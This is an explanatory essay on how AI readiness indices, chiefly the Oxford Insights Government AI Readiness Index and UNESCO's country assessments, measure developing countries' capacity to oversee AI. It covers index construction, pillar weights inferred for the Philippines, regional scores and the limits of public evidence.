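# How readiness indices measure developing countries' capacity to oversee AI

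## What oversight capacity means and how an index is built

An AI readiness index is a score or ranking of how prepared countries are to use or govern artificial intelligence. The best known comes from Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, and covers 195 countries. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026), who wrote the latest edition, report that national governments, UNESCO and the G20 use it as a benchmark. UNESCO also has its own instrument, which examines one country at a time through a questionnaire and consultations and normally leads to a report without a rank.

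A low score can mean that a country has few data centres, no national AI strategy, or a regulator with no staff who can test the software that banks and hospitals buy. The lack of such staff is the hardest of these to see from outside, and it matters a lot in developing countries because they buy much of their AI from abroad. "Developing countries" here means the World Bank's low-income, lower-middle-income and upper-middle-income groups. According to Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026), these include every country with a gross national income of $14,375 or less per person in 2025. The groups reflect only income per person. According to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026), Togo moved up a group in July 2026 mainly because new census results cut its population estimate by 11.7%.

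### The five parts of oversight capacity

Oversight capacity is a government's ability to find out what AI systems do, judge their risks and act on that judgment. These systems range from a local lender's credit-scoring program to a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. This definition follows *What Is Governance?* (Fukuyama, 2013) in focusing on execution. That paper defines governance as a government's ability to make and enforce rules and to deliver services. Fukuyama deliberately left democracy out of the definition so that researchers could study how it relates to governance.

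Oversight capacity has five parts. The first is the legal power a public body needs to demand information, inspect a system, order changes and impose penalties. The second is technical regulatory staff who can test, audit or analyse AI systems themselves. This group does not include lawyers who check that companies have filed their paperwork or engineers who build chatbots for ministries.

The third part is access to systems and information, which a legal power does not guarantee. A developer with no office or assets in the country can ignore the regulator's requests. Oversight also takes computing and money, since tests need hardware or cloud credit and regulators must compete with other employers for skilled testers. The last part is the independence to act, such as by publishing an awkward finding about a system that another ministry has already paid for.

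Most of this list appears in European law. Article 70 of the EU's AI Act obliges member states to give their authorities adequate technical, financial and human resources, as well as infrastructure. Its third paragraph requires enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI technologies. The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, says the authority supervising the market must be independent, and fully independent in fields such as biometrics, law enforcement and border control.

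A country can pass an AI law long before it has an authority to enforce it. EU states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities, and *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a survey of their progress, found most of them behind schedule a week before the deadline. These states are rich and had a binding deadline, so an AI law in a poorer country is, on its own, weak evidence that anyone is enforcing it.

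The five parts also depend on one another. Inspectors cannot examine systems they have no access to, and a regulator that can demand a model but cannot afford to run it learns little from it. Expanding the legal powers of a body with no technical staff may change nothing. This dependence matters when an index adds the parts together.

Another difficulty is that capacity varies within a state. Fukuyama points to Brazil, where researchers speak of "islands of excellence" that a national average would miss. Bersch, Praça and Taylor developed separate capacity measures for more than 300 federal agencies there. AI oversight is likely to be uneven too. The people best able to examine an algorithm may work for the central bank or the medicines regulator and have no connection with the ministry that wrote the AI strategy.

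### Adopting AI and overseeing it

Readiness to adopt AI is different from the capacity to oversee it. Adoption depends on things like electricity, internet connections, usable data, skilled workers, and firms and ministries with money to spend. Some of these also help with oversight, especially engineers, but a government short of engineers has to decide whether they build systems or check them.

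A country can be good at adopting AI and poor at overseeing it. *Why AI readiness rankings are misleading India*, an opinion piece in The Pioneer, argues that this is true of India, which does well across the readiness frameworks. India has a large technical workforce, and hundreds of millions of people now depend on systems linked to Aadhaar, the national identity scheme, for their welfare payments. According to the piece, automated systems can flag millions of cases, but officials cannot review appeals on that scale. This is a columnist's opinion, not a measurement of Indian regulators, but it is plausible because adoption multiplies the decisions that need checking without adding people to check them.

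The reverse case would be a small country with no AI industry and no large data centre. Its central bank employs four statisticians and has the power to demand any lender's credit-scoring model and records of refused applicants. The country would score badly on adoption, but it could still find a discriminatory model and stop its use. A central bank could realistically have such a team, because Fukuyama considers developing countries' central banks incomparably better run than before the debt crises of the 1980s, partly thanks to more professional staff.

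Puerta Pereira (2025), in *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes*, sorts the indices along roughly this line, and places the 2024 edition of the Oxford Insights index on the adoption side. The other main instruments are these:

- The AI Preparedness Index of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) covers 174 countries and concentrates on the conditions for adoption.
- Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool compares 36 countries on research, investment and other AI activity.
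- The Global Index on Responsible AI, from the Global Center on AI Governance, covers human rights, governance and state capacities in 138 countries and jurisdictions.
- The AI and Democratic Values Index, from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, grades the AI policies of 80 countries against twelve questions.
- Tortoise Media's Global AI Index ranks 83 countries on investment, innovation and implementation.
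- The Latin American AI Index scores 19 countries on enabling factors, research and adoption, and governance.
- The OECD.AI Index, from the OECD, has five components that match the recommendations to policymakers in that organisation's AI principles.

### The arithmetic of a composite index

Most readiness indices are composite indices, which combine many indicators into one number by rescaling them and averaging them with weights the makers choose. The standard guide to building them is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the OECD wrote with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

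Index makers begin by choosing indicators, which are single measurements, such as whether a country has a data protection law. They usually group indicators into dimensions and dimensions into pillars. The data protection indicator, for example, might belong to a dimension called "regulation" within a pillar called "governance".

Next they rescale. Indicators come in different units, and nobody can sensibly add a number of inspectors to a percentage of households. A common solution is min-max rescaling:

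rescaled score = (x − min) / (max − min) × 100

Here x is the country's value, and min and max are the lowest and highest values among all the countries. Suppose an index has two indicators. The first gives a government 2 points for a published AI strategy, 1 for only a draft and 0 for neither. The second is the number of trained inspectors, which ranges from 0 to 40 across the countries. Country A has a published strategy and no inspectors. Country B has a draft and 20 inspectors, so its score for inspectors is (20 − 0) / (40 − 0) × 100 = 50.

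| | Published strategy | Trained inspectors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Country B | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The two countries tie, even though country A has nobody who can examine an AI system and country B has twenty people who can. Because the scores are averaged, country A's strength in another area offsets this gap, and a reader who sees only the final column cannot tell that the gap exists.

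In a simple average, a high enough value on one indicator can fully make up for a poor value on any other, a property statisticians call compensability. The OECD gives the example of two countries measured on four indicators, one scoring 21, 1, 1 and 1 and the other scoring 6 on all four. With equal weights their totals are identical, although they describe very different societies. One remedy is the geometric mean, which in this case is the fourth root of the four values multiplied together. It gives the first country 2.14 and the second 6. It also changes the incentives, because one extra point on a weak indicator raises the first country's score by 19%, while one extra point on any indicator raises the second's by only 4%.

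In the toy example, the geometric mean gives country A a score of 0 and country B a score of 50, which better reflects each country's ability to inspect anything. But a single zero makes the whole score zero, so a government with a good law, a budget and no inspectors yet would tie with one that has done nothing. The geometric mean can therefore overstate how strictly the parts of oversight capacity depend on one another, while the simple average treats them as substitutes.

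A rescaled score of 100 means the best value in the sample, which may still be too low for adequate oversight. If the best-staffed country in the world employed three inspectors, it would score 100. A country's score can also change even if nothing in that country has changed. If the leader in the example went from 40 inspectors to 80, country B's score would fall from 50 to 25, although it still had 20 inspectors. Index makers can avoid this by measuring distance from a fixed target, but then somebody has to decide how many inspectors a country needs.

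An index is usually calculated as w₁I₁ + w₂I₂ and so on, where each I is a rescaled indicator and the weights w add up to 1. Most indices use equal weights, but these are value judgements too. The OECD's handbook describes all weights as "essentially value judgements", whatever method is used to set them. The way indicators are grouped also affects how much each one counts. For example, a pillar might have two dimensions, one with a single indicator and the other with five. If the makers average within each dimension and then across the two, the single indicator determines half of the pillar's score, while each of the five determines a tenth.

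Such choices can change a ranking. The handbook recalculates an older United Nations index of technological achievement for 23 countries using several weighting methods. South Korea ranks fifth with equal weights and second when experts set the weights by comparing the indicators in pairs. The Netherlands drops from sixth to eleventh.

Missing data are also a problem, probably a worse one for developing countries. Index makers often fill a gap with an estimate, such as the average of the countries that did report. This is safe only if the gaps are unrelated to the missing values, which, according to the handbook, no statistical test can establish. Governments without inspectors may well be the least likely to report how many they have, and using the average would then credit them with inspectors they do not have.

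Whether to aggregate at all is still disputed. Supporters believe that a summary number captures something real and attracts the attention of the press, and therefore of ministers. Opponents would publish only the separate indicators because they consider the weights arbitrary. The handbook endorses neither position, but it stresses that users should be able to break the total down into its parts.

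### Proxy indicators and construct validity

Better arithmetic cannot help if the indicators measure the wrong thing. In the toy example, the number of inspectors was at least close to the ability being measured. Real indices often lack such a figure and rely on a proxy indicator, which is something easy to observe, such as a published strategy, that stands in for something hard to observe, such as competence. Using proxies is legitimate. In the OECD's example, a researcher who cannot learn how many employees use computers may count those who have access to one. The handbook advises checking a proxy's accuracy wherever the data allow it.

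The IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* can be a distant proxy for a country's capacity to oversee AI. One of its four dimensions is "regulation and ethics". According to Puerta Pereira, that dimension draws on how well the legal framework adapts to digital business models, on government effectiveness, and on voice and accountability. All of these describe government in general. Using them is sensible because a well-run state is more likely to run an AI regulator well, and comparable figures exist for many countries. But a country could close its only AI testing unit without its score changing.

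Researchers have disagreed for years about how to measure states. Fukuyama distinguishes four approaches: procedures, such as hiring on merit; capacity, which includes resources and the professional training of officials; outputs, such as literacy or health; and the autonomy of the bureaucracy. He rejects outputs because they depend on society as much as on government, and prefers to measure capacity and autonomy together. The World Bank's *How can we measure state capacity?* names Rotberg and Boardman among those who think a state's capacity should be judged by what it produces. The output approach looks especially hard to apply to AI, because successful oversight often consists of harm that did not happen. Capacity and autonomy fit better, and they correspond fairly closely to staff, money and independence, three of the five parts above.

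Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is said to measure. Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi (2009) set out its components in *Response to "What Do the Worldwide Governance Indicators Measure?"*, which defends their own indicators against Thomas's argument that the indicators lacked construct validity. Content validity requires a clear definition of the concept, consistent with an underlying theory. Convergent validity requires the measure to correlate with the variables that theory predicts it should, and discriminant validity requires it not to correlate with other variables.

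Kaufmann and his colleagues reject the whole test because choosing measures because they agree with a theory builds the theory into the data. They give the example of a hypothetical theory that corruption is lower in countries that come early in the alphabet. Their own corruption indicator has a correlation of −0.06 with alphabetical order and so fails the test. The alphabetical rank of each country's three-letter code has a correlation of 0.85 and passes, though it doesn't measure corruption.

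This objection matters in practice for AI oversight. Researchers who accepted an oversight score because it rises with national income would be assuming, without evidence, that rich countries oversee AI better. The objection is less of a problem for content validity. On that point, Kaufmann and colleagues reply that scholars have no agreed definition of governance, and that a critic with a better one is free to build a better indicator. That is fair, but a reader can still take a stated definition of oversight capacity and look through an index's indicators for one that records whether the regulator employs anyone able to test a system.

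A regulator's capacity can, in principle, be measured directly. Article 70.6 of the EU's AI Act requires member states to report every two years on the funding and staffing of their AI authorities and to assess whether these are adequate. The states have some interest in a favourable assessment, but the reports cover the regulator itself rather than a proxy. Even the World Bank team that now maintains the Worldwide Governance Indicators accepts that they have a similar limit. Jiang, Jain and colleagues recommend the indicators for comparing broad patterns across the world, and country-level diagnostics for judging a specific institutional reform.

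## How Oxford Insights ranks governments from public evidence

Oxford Insights can rank 195 governments because it does not need their cooperation. Its researchers look for what each government has made public, add figures that other organisations have collected, and turn the result into a score out of 100. The Government AI Readiness Index 2025 came out on 22 December 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Policy Leadership but Infrastructure Falls Short... Korea's AI Readiness Overtaken by China*. Oxford Insights replaced it with a corrected version in January 2026, and its website still listed the 2025 index as the current edition in late October 2026.

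### The case for ranking every government

Iida and colleagues describe the index as a "signal in the noise" for policymakers. In their view, governments want practical advice on responding to a fast-changing technology. A ranking shows them where they stand, what they lack, and which countries have already worked on the same problem.

The best argument for the index is its coverage. It includes 21 more countries than the IMF's index and more than five times as many as Stanford's. It covers Eritrea, Tuvalu and North Korea, and may be the only systematic comparison of AI policy to include places like these.

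Relying on public evidence makes the ranking affordable. Iida and colleagues credit 15 researchers, or one for every 13 countries. No government has to agree to take part or set up a committee, and a country is scored even if its ministries ignore the index. Outsiders can also check the evidence. Anyone who doubts that a country has published an AI strategy can look for it, and Oxford Insights offers the full dataset for download.

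Asking the same questions everywhere also lets countries compare themselves with others in their region. Rwanda and Ghana rank close together, at 74th and 78th, but Rwanda scores much higher on the policy capacity pillar (73.00 against 53.50) and Ghana scores higher on infrastructure (46.12 against 33.92). An official in either country could use these scores to decide whom to ask for advice on each area.

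Ministers do notice the results. Kazakhstan's ministry for artificial intelligence announced a rise of 16 places two days after publication, as reported in The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Leads Central Asia in Government AI Readiness, Ranks 60th Globally*. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation had announced its country's rise a day earlier, in *+14 spots in a year* (2025). Some officials look beyond the rank. *What is the “Government AI Readiness Index”?*, from the Philippine Institute for Development Studies (PIDS), a government research institute, summarises a study that examined the components of the country's 2023 scores. The study found declines in infrastructure, human capital and the representativeness of data, and recommended faster broadband construction, independent governance of open data and more AI training. The OECD's handbook encourages this use of a composite index. A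 press release about a rank is much weaker evidence that the index is useful, since issuing one takes a government little effort.

Iida and colleagues also respond to the complaint that a single ranking imposes a single model of good policy. They accept that their framework is normative, in that it lists things a government ought to think about. But they try to stay neutral about how a government addresses them, so they count voluntary guidelines as well as binding laws. This matters for developing countries, many of which could not enforce a law on the scale of the EU's AI Act. It also means that two countries can earn similar credit even if only one has the power to compel companies to act.

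### Eight editions and a change of question

The remaining argument for ranking is that a yearly index shows change over time. This argument is weaker because Oxford Insights has repeatedly redesigned its index.

The first edition appeared in 2017. Canada's International Development Research Centre, which funds research in developing countries, commissioned the second. In *Government AI Readiness Index 2019*, Oxford Insights (2019) warned that governments in the Global South could miss the benefits of AI, and that its uneven use could widen global inequality. In *Government AI Readiness Index 2020*, Shearer, Stirling and Pasquarelli (2020) tripled the number of indicators to 33 and raised the number of dimensions from four to ten, but kept the original question of how ready a government was to use AI in delivering public services.

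By 2021 the index covered 160 countries and grouped its 42 indicators into three pillars. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute explains that each pillar was based on a hypothesis about what a government needs before it can use AI. The Government pillar covered strategy, regulation, ethics and officials' digital skills. The Technology Sector pillar reflected the idea that governments depend on companies for AI tools. The third pillar covered the data and infrastructure that those tools run on.

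The 2024 edition kept this structure, with 40 indicators and 188 countries, as The Tashkent Times reported. According to UCLA's *Data Critique*, a review of the 2024 dataset, it used plain averages and gave the three pillars equal weight. A country's strategy, rules and officials' skills therefore made up a third of its score, and its companies, data and networks made up the rest. These proportions help explain why Puerta Pereira classed the 2024 edition as a measure of adoption.

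The 2025 edition has a new question, 29 more indicators and seven more countries, so its ranks are not strictly comparable with those from 2024. Iida and colleagues still compare them, and treat Spain's rise from 31st to 13th and China's from 23rd to 8th as signs of progress. Some of this progress is probably real. In 2025, for example, Spain launched a national regulator for AI safety. But nobody can tell from the ranks how much of Spain's rise reflects its policy and how much reflects the new design.

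### What the 2025 edition measures

The new question is "To what extent can a government harness AI to benefit the public?" Iida and colleagues changed it partly because public services are only one of the ways AI reaches people. A government can also promote AI in particular industries, or buy it for hospitals and schools. They also argue that benefits are not inevitable, so a ready government has to limit the harm AI does to individuals and society. The old question left this out, so the new one brings the index closer to oversight, though it is still mainly about getting benefits from AI.

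The 69 indicators belong to 14 dimensions, which in turn form six pillars:

| Pillar | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Policy Capacity | A national vision for AI, and commitment to it through resources and international cooperation |
| Governance | Principles for developing and using AI, and an environment in which organisations comply with rules |
| AI Infrastructure | Computing capacity, supporting technical infrastructure, and good data |
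| Public Sector Adoption | Digital policy that encourages trials of AI, and online delivery of government services |
| Development and Diffusion | Skilled people, a mature AI industry, and use of AI across the economy |
| Resilience | Management of AI's social, economic and environmental effects, and preparation for risks to safety and security |

The index connects its pillars with a theory of change, an account of how one thing is supposed to lead to another. Suppose a government wants AI to help read chest X-rays in rural clinics. It begins with policy capacity, by making this a priority and finding money for it. It then acts mainly through governance, such as rules on patient data and software accuracy, and infrastructure, which here means computing power and a good collection of X-ray images. With both in place, public hospitals can try the software and expand its use if it works, while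 local companies and engineers adapt it and sell it elsewhere. Resilience covers the consequences, such as new security risks or changes to radiographers' jobs.

The theory is plausible, and stating it gives the index the clear definition that content validity requires. But Iida and colleagues do not test whether countries with higher scores have gone on to get more public benefit from AI. They also define readiness so broadly that both a new data centre and a new safety rule raise it, even though only the rule helps anyone find out what an AI system does.

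### Documents, memberships and borrowed figures

Some of the evidence behind the scores comes from desk research, in which a researcher looks for a document, a budget or a membership and records what is there. The rest comes from indices and datasets that other organisations maintain.

The 2024 edition borrows heavily from other indices and surveys. According to UCLA, the sources for the infrastructure dimension are a United Nations index of telecommunications, the Top500 list of supercomputers, the Economist Intelligence Unit's index of internet access, an index of mobile connectivity from the GSMA, which represents mobile operators, and a World Economic Forum survey of business executives. For data availability, Oxford Insights combined its own desk research with figures from the International Telecommunication Union, the Global Data Barometer and others. Borrowing saves a lot of work and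 lets the index cover countries that the firm has never studied closely. But each borrowed index has its own weights and gaps, and its figures are only as recent as its last update. An executive survey also records opinions about a country rather than measurements of it.

The scores in the 2025 edition suggest how the index mixes graded checks with measured quantities. All but three of the 195 Policy Capacity scores in the January table end in .00 or .50. Twelve countries score exactly 4.00, eleven score exactly 15.50 and eighteen score zero. A continuous quantity such as internet speed would be unlikely to produce so many ties, so this pillar almost certainly adds up a small number of graded checks, such as whether a strategy exists. AI Infrastructure scores, by contrast, range from 16.63 for Burundi to 91.77 for the United States, with no zeros, which fits a pillar built mostly from measured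 quantities.

Checks like these can group countries in surprising ways. Egypt and Serbia have perfect scores for Policy Capacity, as do Australia and the United Kingdom, while Switzerland has 39 and Slovakia 19. Egypt's score is partly deserved, since it published an updated strategy in 2025. But the pillar is meant to show whether a government can design and implement effective AI policies, and few people would conclude from these scores that Switzerland's civil service is much less able to do so than Egypt's.

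Governance seems to mix both kinds of evidence. Six countries, including Peru, Slovenia and the United Arab Emirates, score exactly 72.50, while many others have scores that no simple checklist would produce.

The commentary on Sub-Saharan Africa shows what the researchers looked for under Governance and Resilience. Iida and colleagues counted 14 countries in the region that were developing ethical principles for AI, but only Namibia had published a set. Thirteen had strategies that included a commitment to monitor risks, though only four had a detailed method for assessing them. That distinction is useful because a method at least tells officials what to do. But these are all checks on documents, and a researcher can read a risk-assessment method online without learning whether anyone in the ministry has ever used it.

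The index also counts memberships. Iida and colleagues explain the Pacific's fifth place among nine regions for Resilience by noting that Australia and New Zealand have both joined the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and set up their own institutes. An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, so having one is better evidence of oversight than a paragraph in a strategy. But a yes/no record of whether an institute exists leaves out its size, which can range from two employees to two hundred.

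### Working out the Philippines' score

The main report gives each country's pillar scores but not the weights used to combine them into a total. The weights matter for the Philippines, whose six pillar scores in the January version have a simple average of 64.8. In December, *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025) reported a total of only 57.76.

Comparing published pillar scores with published totals indicates how much weight each pillar carries. The AI Infrastructure pillar and the Development and Diffusion pillar appear to count for 25% each, Governance and Public Sector Adoption for 15% each, and Policy Capacity and Resilience for 10% each. Applied to the January pillar scores of 14 countries, from the United States to Fiji, these weights give the published totals to within 0.01. They also fit Lebanon's December total of 34.38, published by the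 Lebanese bank Credit Libanais. The weights are inferred, but a different set is very unlikely.

| Pillar | Weight | December score | Points | January score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Capacity | 10% | 84.50 | 8.45 | 84.50 | 8.45 |
| AI Infrastructure | 25% | 48.11 | 12.03 | 49.50 | 12.38 |
| Governance | 15% | 70.84 | 10.63 | 83.34 | 12.50 |
| Public Sector Adoption | 15% | 69.17 | 10.38 | 69.17 | 10.38 |
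| Development and Diffusion | 25% | 42.46 | 10.62 | 43.96 | 10.99 |
| Resilience | 10% | 56.62 | 5.66 | 58.17 | 5.82 |
| Total | 100% | | 57.76 | | 60.51 |

The points do not add up exactly to the totals because of rounding. The weights account for about 4.3 points of the gap between 64.8 and 57.76, because the Philippines scores highest on Policy Capacity, which has little weight, and lowest on the two pillars with the most weight. The January corrections account for the other 2.8 points, mainly by raising Governance by exactly 12.50. Such a round number suggests that Oxford Insights rescored a single check, though this cannot be confirmed from the published table.

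Because the total is a weighted average, a high score in one pillar can offset a low score in another, and the weights determine by how much. Governance and Resilience, the pillars closest to oversight, together make up 25% of the total, the same as AI Infrastructure alone. Raising its Governance score by 20 points would add 3 points to a government's total, while the same increase in AI Infrastructure would add 5.

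The choice of pillar weights, which most readers of the ranking will never see, changes the order of countries. South Africa ranks 65th with a total of about 53.9, and Kenya ranks 68th with about 52.6. If all six pillars counted equally, Kenya would have 57.9 and South Africa 53.8. Kenya scores much higher on Policy Capacity and on Resilience, where it ranks 18th in the world, but South Africa scores 60.05 for infrastructure, compared with Kenya's 39.17.

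The index's actual weights lower Kenya's score by more than 5 points compared with equal weights, and raise the United States' score by about 0.7. But not every poor country loses points. Tuvalu gains about 3 because it has almost no AI policy and its highest score, though still low, is for infrastructure.

Scores in the middle of the table are close together, so even a lightly weighted pillar can change a country's rank considerably. Morocco ranks 86th and scores 23 for Policy Capacity. If it matched Egypt's score of 100 on that pillar and nothing else changed, its total would rise by 7.7 points and it would rank 71st.

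Pillar scores can also conflict with what people in a country observe. Dominic Vincent Ligot of the Philippine AI Business Association told Cruz that public sector adoption was among the country's biggest weaknesses, but its score of 69.17 was the third highest of the country's six pillar scores. Ligot may have misread the table, or he may know something about how Philippine agencies use AI that the indicators don't capture. The pillar gives credit for putting government services online, so a country could score well on it while using very little AI.

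### How developing countries scored

The regional averages fall roughly in line with income:

| Region | Average score | Highest-ranked country |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 81.51 | United States (1st) |
| Western Europe | 64.42 | France (2nd) |
| Eastern Europe | 54.31 | Estonia (21st) |
| East Asia | 50.32 | South Korea (5th) |
| Middle East and North Africa | 45.51 | Saudi Arabia (15th) |
| South and Central Asia | 42.08 | India (27th) |
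| Latin America and the Caribbean | 35.20 | Brazil (22nd) |
| Pacific | 31.05 | Australia (9th) |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 29.12 | South Africa (65th) |

Each country counts equally in its region's average, regardless of size. North America's average is the mean of the scores for the United States and Canada. In Latin America and the Caribbean, Grenada counts as much as Brazil, and the many small island states pull the average well below the scores of the countries where most of the region's people live. Brazil scored 69.55, Chile 59.30, Uruguay 58.47 and Peru 56.52. Brazil nearly matches Estonia's 69.56, partly because it scored 94.78 for Public Sector Adoption.

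Scores also vary widely within Sub-Saharan Africa. Mauritius, Kenya and Nigeria follow South Africa closely at 67th, 68th and 70th, and eight more countries in the region are in the top 100. South Sudan and Guinea-Bissau hold the last two places in the world, with total scores of about 12. Iida and colleagues identify infrastructure and public sector adoption as the region's most important gaps. They report that 29 of its countries have an AI strategy in place or under development, so policy has moved faster than computing capacity. Nigeria, for example, ranks 35th in the world for Policy Capacity, but its infrastructure score is 39.10.

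Latin America and the Caribbean is weakest in Development and Diffusion, where it ranks last of the nine regions, just behind Sub-Saharan Africa. This pillar covers skilled people, and Iida and colleagues mention that Caribbean countries in particular are losing AI specialists to emigration. That could hurt oversight as well as industry, because regulators hire from the same small group of specialists.

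Publishing an AI strategy seems to improve a country's ranking. Jamaica rose from 122nd to 99th, which Iida and colleagues connect with its new AI strategy. Sri Lanka, ranked 80th, scores 72.50 for Policy Capacity, while its other five scores range from about 33 to 57. Bhutan, ranked 101st, shows the opposite pattern, with 73.11 for Public Sector Adoption and only 12 for Policy Capacity. These profiles are more informative about oversight than the total scores, but neither shows who in the country's government could test an AI system.

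### What public evidence misses

Oxford Insights admits that its evidence is incomplete, most openly in the case of China. Iida and colleagues think China's 8th place probably understates its readiness. The Chinese government discloses little about some of its programmes, outsiders have limited access to data on how AI is used there, and the country's technology industry works largely apart from Western platforms and standards. Oxford Insights still leaves the score as the evidence produced it, which is the right decision because adjusting it by guesswork would be worse.

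Similar problems must affect many developing countries, for more ordinary reasons. A central bank may have an internal procedure for testing lenders' software that it has never put online. A ministry's website may be years out of date, or a document may exist only in a language that none of the 15 researchers reads. China is important enough for the index's makers to notice that something is missing, but no one is likely to point out that the score of a country such as Togo looks too low.

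Oxford Insights is now trying to fill such gaps by asking governments directly. Iida and colleagues ended the January version with an invitation to submit evidence for the 2026 edition. Oxford Insights explained the reasons for the invitation in an article on 4 August 2026, and its website has a permanent page for submissions.

Government submissions should help countries that do more than they publish, and they require far less from a government than a full country assessment. They could also create a new bias, because preparing a good submission takes staff, time and interest in the result. Governments such as Kazakhstan's and Ukraine's, which announced their ranks within two days, have strong reason to take part. The 18 countries that scored zero for Policy Capacity probably have the fewest officials available to write a submission. If mainly interested and well-staffed governments respond,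 the scheme could widen the gap between countries whose work is visible to the index and those whose work is not.

Submissions also weaken one of the index's main strengths, which is that outsiders can check the evidence. Outsiders can't see a file that a ministry sends to the consultancy unless the consultancy publishes it. A government choosing its own evidence will tend to leave out unfavourable facts, such as an inspection unit losing its budget. The most useful submissions on oversight capacity would cover facts that are hard to embellish, such as the number of technical staff in post, the systems they examined during the year and what happened as a result.

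Oxford Insights sells advice to governments as well as ranking them. It lists a project on building AI capacity in Kenya's public sector, for the Kenyan government and the United Nations Development Programme, and has done work for ministries in Britain and Bulgaria. The advisory council for the 2025 edition also includes an adviser to Bangladesh's AI programme and a director at AI Singapore. These connections are useful because people who have worked inside governments know which documents matter and which are for show, but they also give the firm a commercial interest in governments caring about their rank. None of this is evidence of favouritism, and Kenya ranked only 68th. But a government could pay the firm for help with a strategy and later submit that strategy to the firm as evidence of readiness. If the firm published every submission and the score it earned, outsiders could check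 how it had handled such a case.

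## How UNESCO and UNDP assess one country at a time

Bangladesh ranks 75th in the Oxford Insights index, but the ranking doesn't show which problem its government should tackle first. In November 2025, UNESCO, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) and Bangladesh's government released a report on Bangladesh alone. According to *Bangladesh's AI Moment* (Wasif, 2026), the report sets out 15 priority actions and documents fragmented data systems, a shortage of the processors that AI runs on, outdated curricula, and teaching on AI ethics that is "nearly absent".

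### Why examine countries separately

UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023), the manual for its country assessments, says that a gap in a country's readiness can come from a lack of resources, a lack of capacity or political obstacles, and that each may need a different institutional response. Suppose two countries have no rules on how ministries buy AI, one because nobody in government knows enough to draft them and the other because a good draft has been stuck in parliament for six years. Both would score zero on an index, but a training course would help only the first.

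People inside a country also know things that desk research misses. A central bank official, for example, can describe an unpublished testing procedure. Local experts can also explain why a system fails. UNESCO (2025) gives an example from Senegal, where farming tools trained only on data from urban, French-speaking areas did not work well in rural areas or in local languages. This would be hard to learn from an international dataset.

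Assessing a single country can also show differences within it. Foresight Consulting (2024), the firm that carried out UNESCO's assessment of Chile, found that ministries with experience combining databases for welfare programmes were better prepared for AI and had more guidelines, while others were only beginning to explore it. Opinions also varied by region, with discussions turning to mining in the north and to AI's effects on the environment in the south.

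Finally, a country assessment is meant to lead to improvements, so it ends with recommendations that can take account of the government's budget and politics. UNDP says its assessments help states write strategies suited to their economies and priorities, and do not impose a single model. Oxford Insights, by contrast, has to apply the same weights to Tuvalu and the United States.

The case for assessing one country at a time is strong, and for a government that wants to improve its oversight of AI, it is stronger than the case for ranking countries. But it depends on officials being frank with the assessors and on somebody acting on the results.

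### From the 2021 Recommendation to five dimensions

UNESCO's method comes from its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which all 193 member states adopted on 23 November 2021. The Recommendation contains values, principles and policies for governments to follow, but it is not a treaty and UNESCO cannot enforce it. In paragraph 49, the members recognised that countries would be at different stages of readiness to carry it out, and called readiness "a dynamic status". They gave UNESCO the task of developing a method to help "interested Member States" find out how ready they were.

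Under this wording, the assessment is voluntary and measures readiness to implement AI ethically, as the Recommendation describes, rather than readiness to benefit from AI in general. It therefore comes closer to measuring oversight than most indices do. UNESCO's definition of the capacity it wants to build starts with the ability to assess AI systems in line with the Recommendation.

UNESCO's staff wrote a first draft, and a group of more than 20 experts then revised it in five subgroups, one for each dimension. UNESCO launched the method in Prague in December 2022 and published the full questionnaire the following year. The five dimensions are:

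- **Legal and regulatory:** AI strategies and laws, data protection, data sharing, procurement, freedom of information, remedies for harm, online safety, and skills in the public sector.
- **Social and cultural:** gaps in internet use between men and women and between town and country, trust in technology, the environment, health, and the preservation of heritage and languages.
- **Economic:** jobs that need AI skills, companies' spending on AI services, and investment.
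- **Scientific and educational:** research spending and publications, AI specialists, patents, and teaching in schools and universities.
- **Technological and infrastructural:** electricity and internet access, data centres, technical standards, and the quality of official statistics.

### How an assessment proceeds

UNESCO's manual includes a plan that its field offices can adapt to the country and the budget. A government may request an assessment, or UNESCO may choose the country after consulting its field offices. UNESCO then seeks support from senior politicians, so that ministries will cooperate, while it sets up a national team. Ideally the team includes UNESCO staff, officials from several ministries, academics, and people from civil society and business.

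An independent consultant or research organisation carries out the assessment with this team. Foresight did this in Chile and the law firm Ikigai Law in India. Where money is short, one consultant may cover several countries. UNESCO trains the team at a launch event, where the participants also agree on a timetable.

The team then fills in the questionnaire. Many of the numbers come from public datasets, and UNESCO can enter them in advance. The team bases the other answers on laws, policy documents and information from ministries. UNESCO does not expect an answer to every question, but it wants enough to cover every category. It also encourages teams to add facts that no question covers. Halfway through, the team can hold a workshop on what is still missing. If a ministry is slow to provide data, this is the time to go back to the senior politicians.

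Consultations bring in people outside the team. In Chile, more than 200 people attended meetings in six regions, and more than 100 experts joined online. They discussed six subjects, including work, democracy and regulation. They also imagined good and bad futures for 2050, then worked backwards to what the country should do now. India held five consultations, the last in New Delhi on 3 June 2025, according to PIB (2025), the government's press office. Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI* (2026) reports that India consulted more than 600 people.

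At a concluding workshop, the team presents a draft report and collects comments. UNESCO publishes the final version on its online observatory, with a roadmap that it draws up in consultation with the government. The government can ask for another assessment later to track its progress. Chile finished its first assessment in less than a year, according to Indice Latam, the website of the Latin American AI Index.

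The government is involved at every stage, which provides some of the method's information but is also its main weakness. A ministry that expects a bad result can decline to take part, so the countries with published reports are partly self-selected. Foresight notes this reluctance and recommends tying the assessment to something the government already wants. In Chile, the science ministry wanted to update the national AI policy, which gave it a reason to provide thorough information.

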